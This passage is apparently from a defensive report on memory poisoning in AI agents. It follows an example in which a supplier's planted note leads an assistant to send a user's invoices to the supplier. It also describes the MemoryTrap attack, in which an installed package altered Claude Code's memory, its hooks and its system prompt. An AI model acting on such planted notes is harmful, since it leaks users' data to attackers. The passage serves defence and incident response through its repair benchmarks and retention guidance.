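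The firm first has to find the notes responsible. One method is to repeat the task, leaving out a different retrieved note each time, and see which omission changes the result. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this takes one full replay per note, including the agent's actions. The method can also fail when two notes contain the same instruction, because removing only one of them doesn't change the result. For this firm, searching the store and the customer records for the supplier's address would be quicker.

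*OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source tool from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The tool screens every memory read and write and compares the store with saved digital fingerprints to detect changes made outside the normal route. Like SMSR's signatures, the fingerprints wouldn't expose the supplier's note, so the tool's other detectors would have to recognise its content.

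As soon as the firm suspects a false note, it should stop all memory writes and pause the assistant's unattended actions, since each new session could otherwise spread the problem further. It should also keep a copy of the damaged store as evidence. *MemTX*, a system summarised in *When Evidence Changes* (2026), builds a similar pause into normal operation. It treats new notes as provisional and, until it commits them, blocks irreversible actions that could depend on them.

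### Going back without losing everything

The firm can now load a snapshot, a saved copy of the store, from before session 3. This removes the supplier's note and everything the assistant derived from it, but also every legitimate note saved since then. The firm can restore the legitimate notes one at a time after checking their sources.

Alternatively, it can keep the current store and delete whatever came from an untrusted source. *memorywire* (2026) tested this and six other procedures on PurgeBench, a benchmark by the same developers that plants 30 hostile entries in a store. If $E$ is the share of hostile content removed, $U$ the share of usefulness retained and $R$ the resistance to the content coming back, the score is

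$$\frac{2EU}{E+U} \times R.$$

Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero, the first because $E$ is zero and the second because $U$ is zero. Deleting by source scored highest, at 0.64, which a procedure would get if all three values were 0.8. It removed four of the five classes of hostile entry but not the "entangled" ones. The test used only thirty entries, but the result supports recording sources before anything goes wrong.

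*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing memory when a note is already known to be bad. The method uses recorded links to find the claims, plans, actions and other notes that depended on the bad one. It keeps any that also have independent support, deletes the bad note, and repeats the affected steps needed for a correct answer.

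They tested this on 150 invented cases with GPT-4o. The table shows how often each repair corrected the failed answer, and how often the answer was also correct when the agent repeated the request with the repaired memory. The second column is the paper's recovery rate multiplied by the share of recoveries that lasted.

| Repair | Corrected at once | Corrected and still right when repeated | Model calls |
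|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the whole memory | 41% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Delete every retrieved note | 34% | 19% | 4.1 |
| A model reviews the log and plans the repair | 77% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, repeat only what the answer needs | 85% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, repeat nearly every step | 84% | 78% | 24.0 |

For a firm that will keep using the store, the second column matters more than the 85% the paper emphasises. In that column, repeating nearly everything does best, and the selective method does worse than letting a model plan the repair. Wiping the memory often fails because the agent also loses notes it needs to answer correctly.

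The experiment provides little evidence about removing derived notes. Of 143 notes that might have needed removal, 141 counted as independently supported, and the method quarantined none. Its standard of support is lenient because one sound source can preserve a whole note. For example, a summary might read "April's invoices went out a week late, with copies to the supplier." Ana's instruction supports the first half, so the method could keep both halves. For notes about payments or recipients, it would be safer to delete the summary and rebuild it from the remaining sources.

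Asking an agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. Chen and colleagues gave agents a neutral repair request that didn't identify the bad note. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the note in 86% of successfully poisoned cases, but did so without losing any required legitimate notes in only 56%. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, OpenClaw did both in 93% of cases and HERMES in 24%, so builders should test the repair as well as the defence.

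The search also has to extend beyond the memory store. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code that Cisco researchers demonstrated. A developer copied a project and approved installing a software package, which then changed the agent's memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points. The hostile text also reached the system prompt. Clearing the memory alone would have left the changed hooks in place. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, which closed the particular route the researchers had found for giving hostile text high authority.

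### The invoices that already went out

After repairing the memory, the firm still has to deal with the leaked invoices. It needs a log of which notes were in the context for each action, so that it can list every session that the supplier's note, or notes derived from it, could have influenced. It can then tell the affected customers and ask the supplier to delete the copies. If the invoices contain personal data, European law may also require the firm to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

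Ana should receive the exact false note, its source, the affected dates and a list of what the firm removed or restored. She couldn't work out which customers to call from a message saying only that her assistant's memory "has been updated".

Before turning writes back on, the firm should correct the customer records and repeat the April request with simulated email. It should also check that the assistant still applies Ana's €5,000 rule, in case the repair deleted it.

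### How long to keep each record

Expiry dates would remove some bad notes without a repair. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a supplier's document gives a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date, and on 13 July it pays an obsolete account. In Wang and colleagues' repair tests, 78% of the apparent recoveries from outdated notes failed when the agent repeated the request.

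Every retention period gives something up, whether it is short or long.

| Record | Cost of a short period | Cost of a long period |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary instructions | Ana repeats those that still apply | An old exception becomes a habit |
| Preferences and rules | Ana has to confirm them often, and may stop reading the requests | A false or outdated note can affect more sessions |
| Original conversations | Nobody can rebuild a damaged summary | More private material for staff or a court to read |
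| Snapshots | No clean copy may remain when someone finds the fault | Deleted notes survive in the copies |
| Action logs | The firm can't tell whom a false note affected | The log becomes another record of private information |

In Ana's case, about ten weeks pass between the supplier's email and Tom's discovery. If the firm keeps snapshots for 30 days, they all contain the false note by then. Keeping them for 90 days would leave a clean copy, but it would also preserve for 90 days anything Ana had deleted.

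Using a note shouldn't extend its expiry date. The assistant retrieves the supplier's note whenever it sends invoices, so if each use renewed the note, it would never expire. A new confirmation from Ana or an official record is a better reason to renew it. A summary should also expire as soon as any of its sources does, so that the software has to rebuild it without the expired information. Otherwise, a summary with a later expiry date could still include the April delay after that information expires in May.

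### Erasing a true note

Suppose Ana now asks the firm to erase every mention of her surgery. The note is accurate, but the firm removes it in much the same way as a false one. It pauses writes so that no background process makes another copy, finds the original conversation, and traces the notes, summaries and search entries derived from it. It then deletes those or rebuilds them without any mention of the surgery.

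The firm can remove a false note and still keep a summary that another source confirms, but if Ana wants a fact erased, the firm has to erase any other source for it too.

Search indexes are easy to overlook when deleting a chat. Elevate Consult, in a commentary on OWASP's data-security guidance, reports that firms rarely record the source of the embeddings they store for vector search. A searchable trace of the chat can therefore remain after deletion, with no record of where it came from.

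If the firm restores an old backup after an attack, it can bring back notes it had erased, such as the one about the surgery. To prevent this, the firm could keep a list of the deleted notes' identifiers, without their text, and delete those notes again after every restore. It should then check the files directly and ask the assistant about the surgery in several ways, since Jarin and colleagues could still recover some facts from commercial assistants after deleting everything they could.

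Providers' promises cover only some of these copies. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it told users that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it. OpenAI usually removes deleted chats within 30 days, but there are exceptions, including the court order of 2025. In 2025, Anthropic also promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, but it kept conversations longer if its safety systems had flagged them. At that time, Google kept Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even when the user deleted the originals. A firm that builds on such services should ask what happens to summaries, indexes and backups, because a promise to delete "chats" may cover none of them.

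### What OWASP and public bodies ask for

OWASP (2025) lists memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it developed with more than 100 experts and published in December 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the attack as planting false knowledge, biased logic or hidden triggers in memory, retrieval stores or the context window, with effects across sessions or agents.

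PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists five defences: checking content before saving it to memory, separating memory by user and organisation, scoring sources, letting unverified notes fade, and having people review high-risk retrievals. PointGuard AI sells such protections, but the list is sensible. It doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, a number of later sessions to test or a time by which unverified notes should disappear. It also doesn't set a number of test trajectories, so a firm could follow all five points whether it ran 10 or 3,000.

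OWASP has no legal authority, and public bodies had published little specifically about agent memory by late 2026. One exception was Spain's data-protection regulator, which called in February for separate memory compartments, cleaning and strict retention periods. But cleaning can mean anything from deleting one note to repeating every step that depended on it, and the repair tests suggest that whether the fault comes back depends largely on how much is redone.
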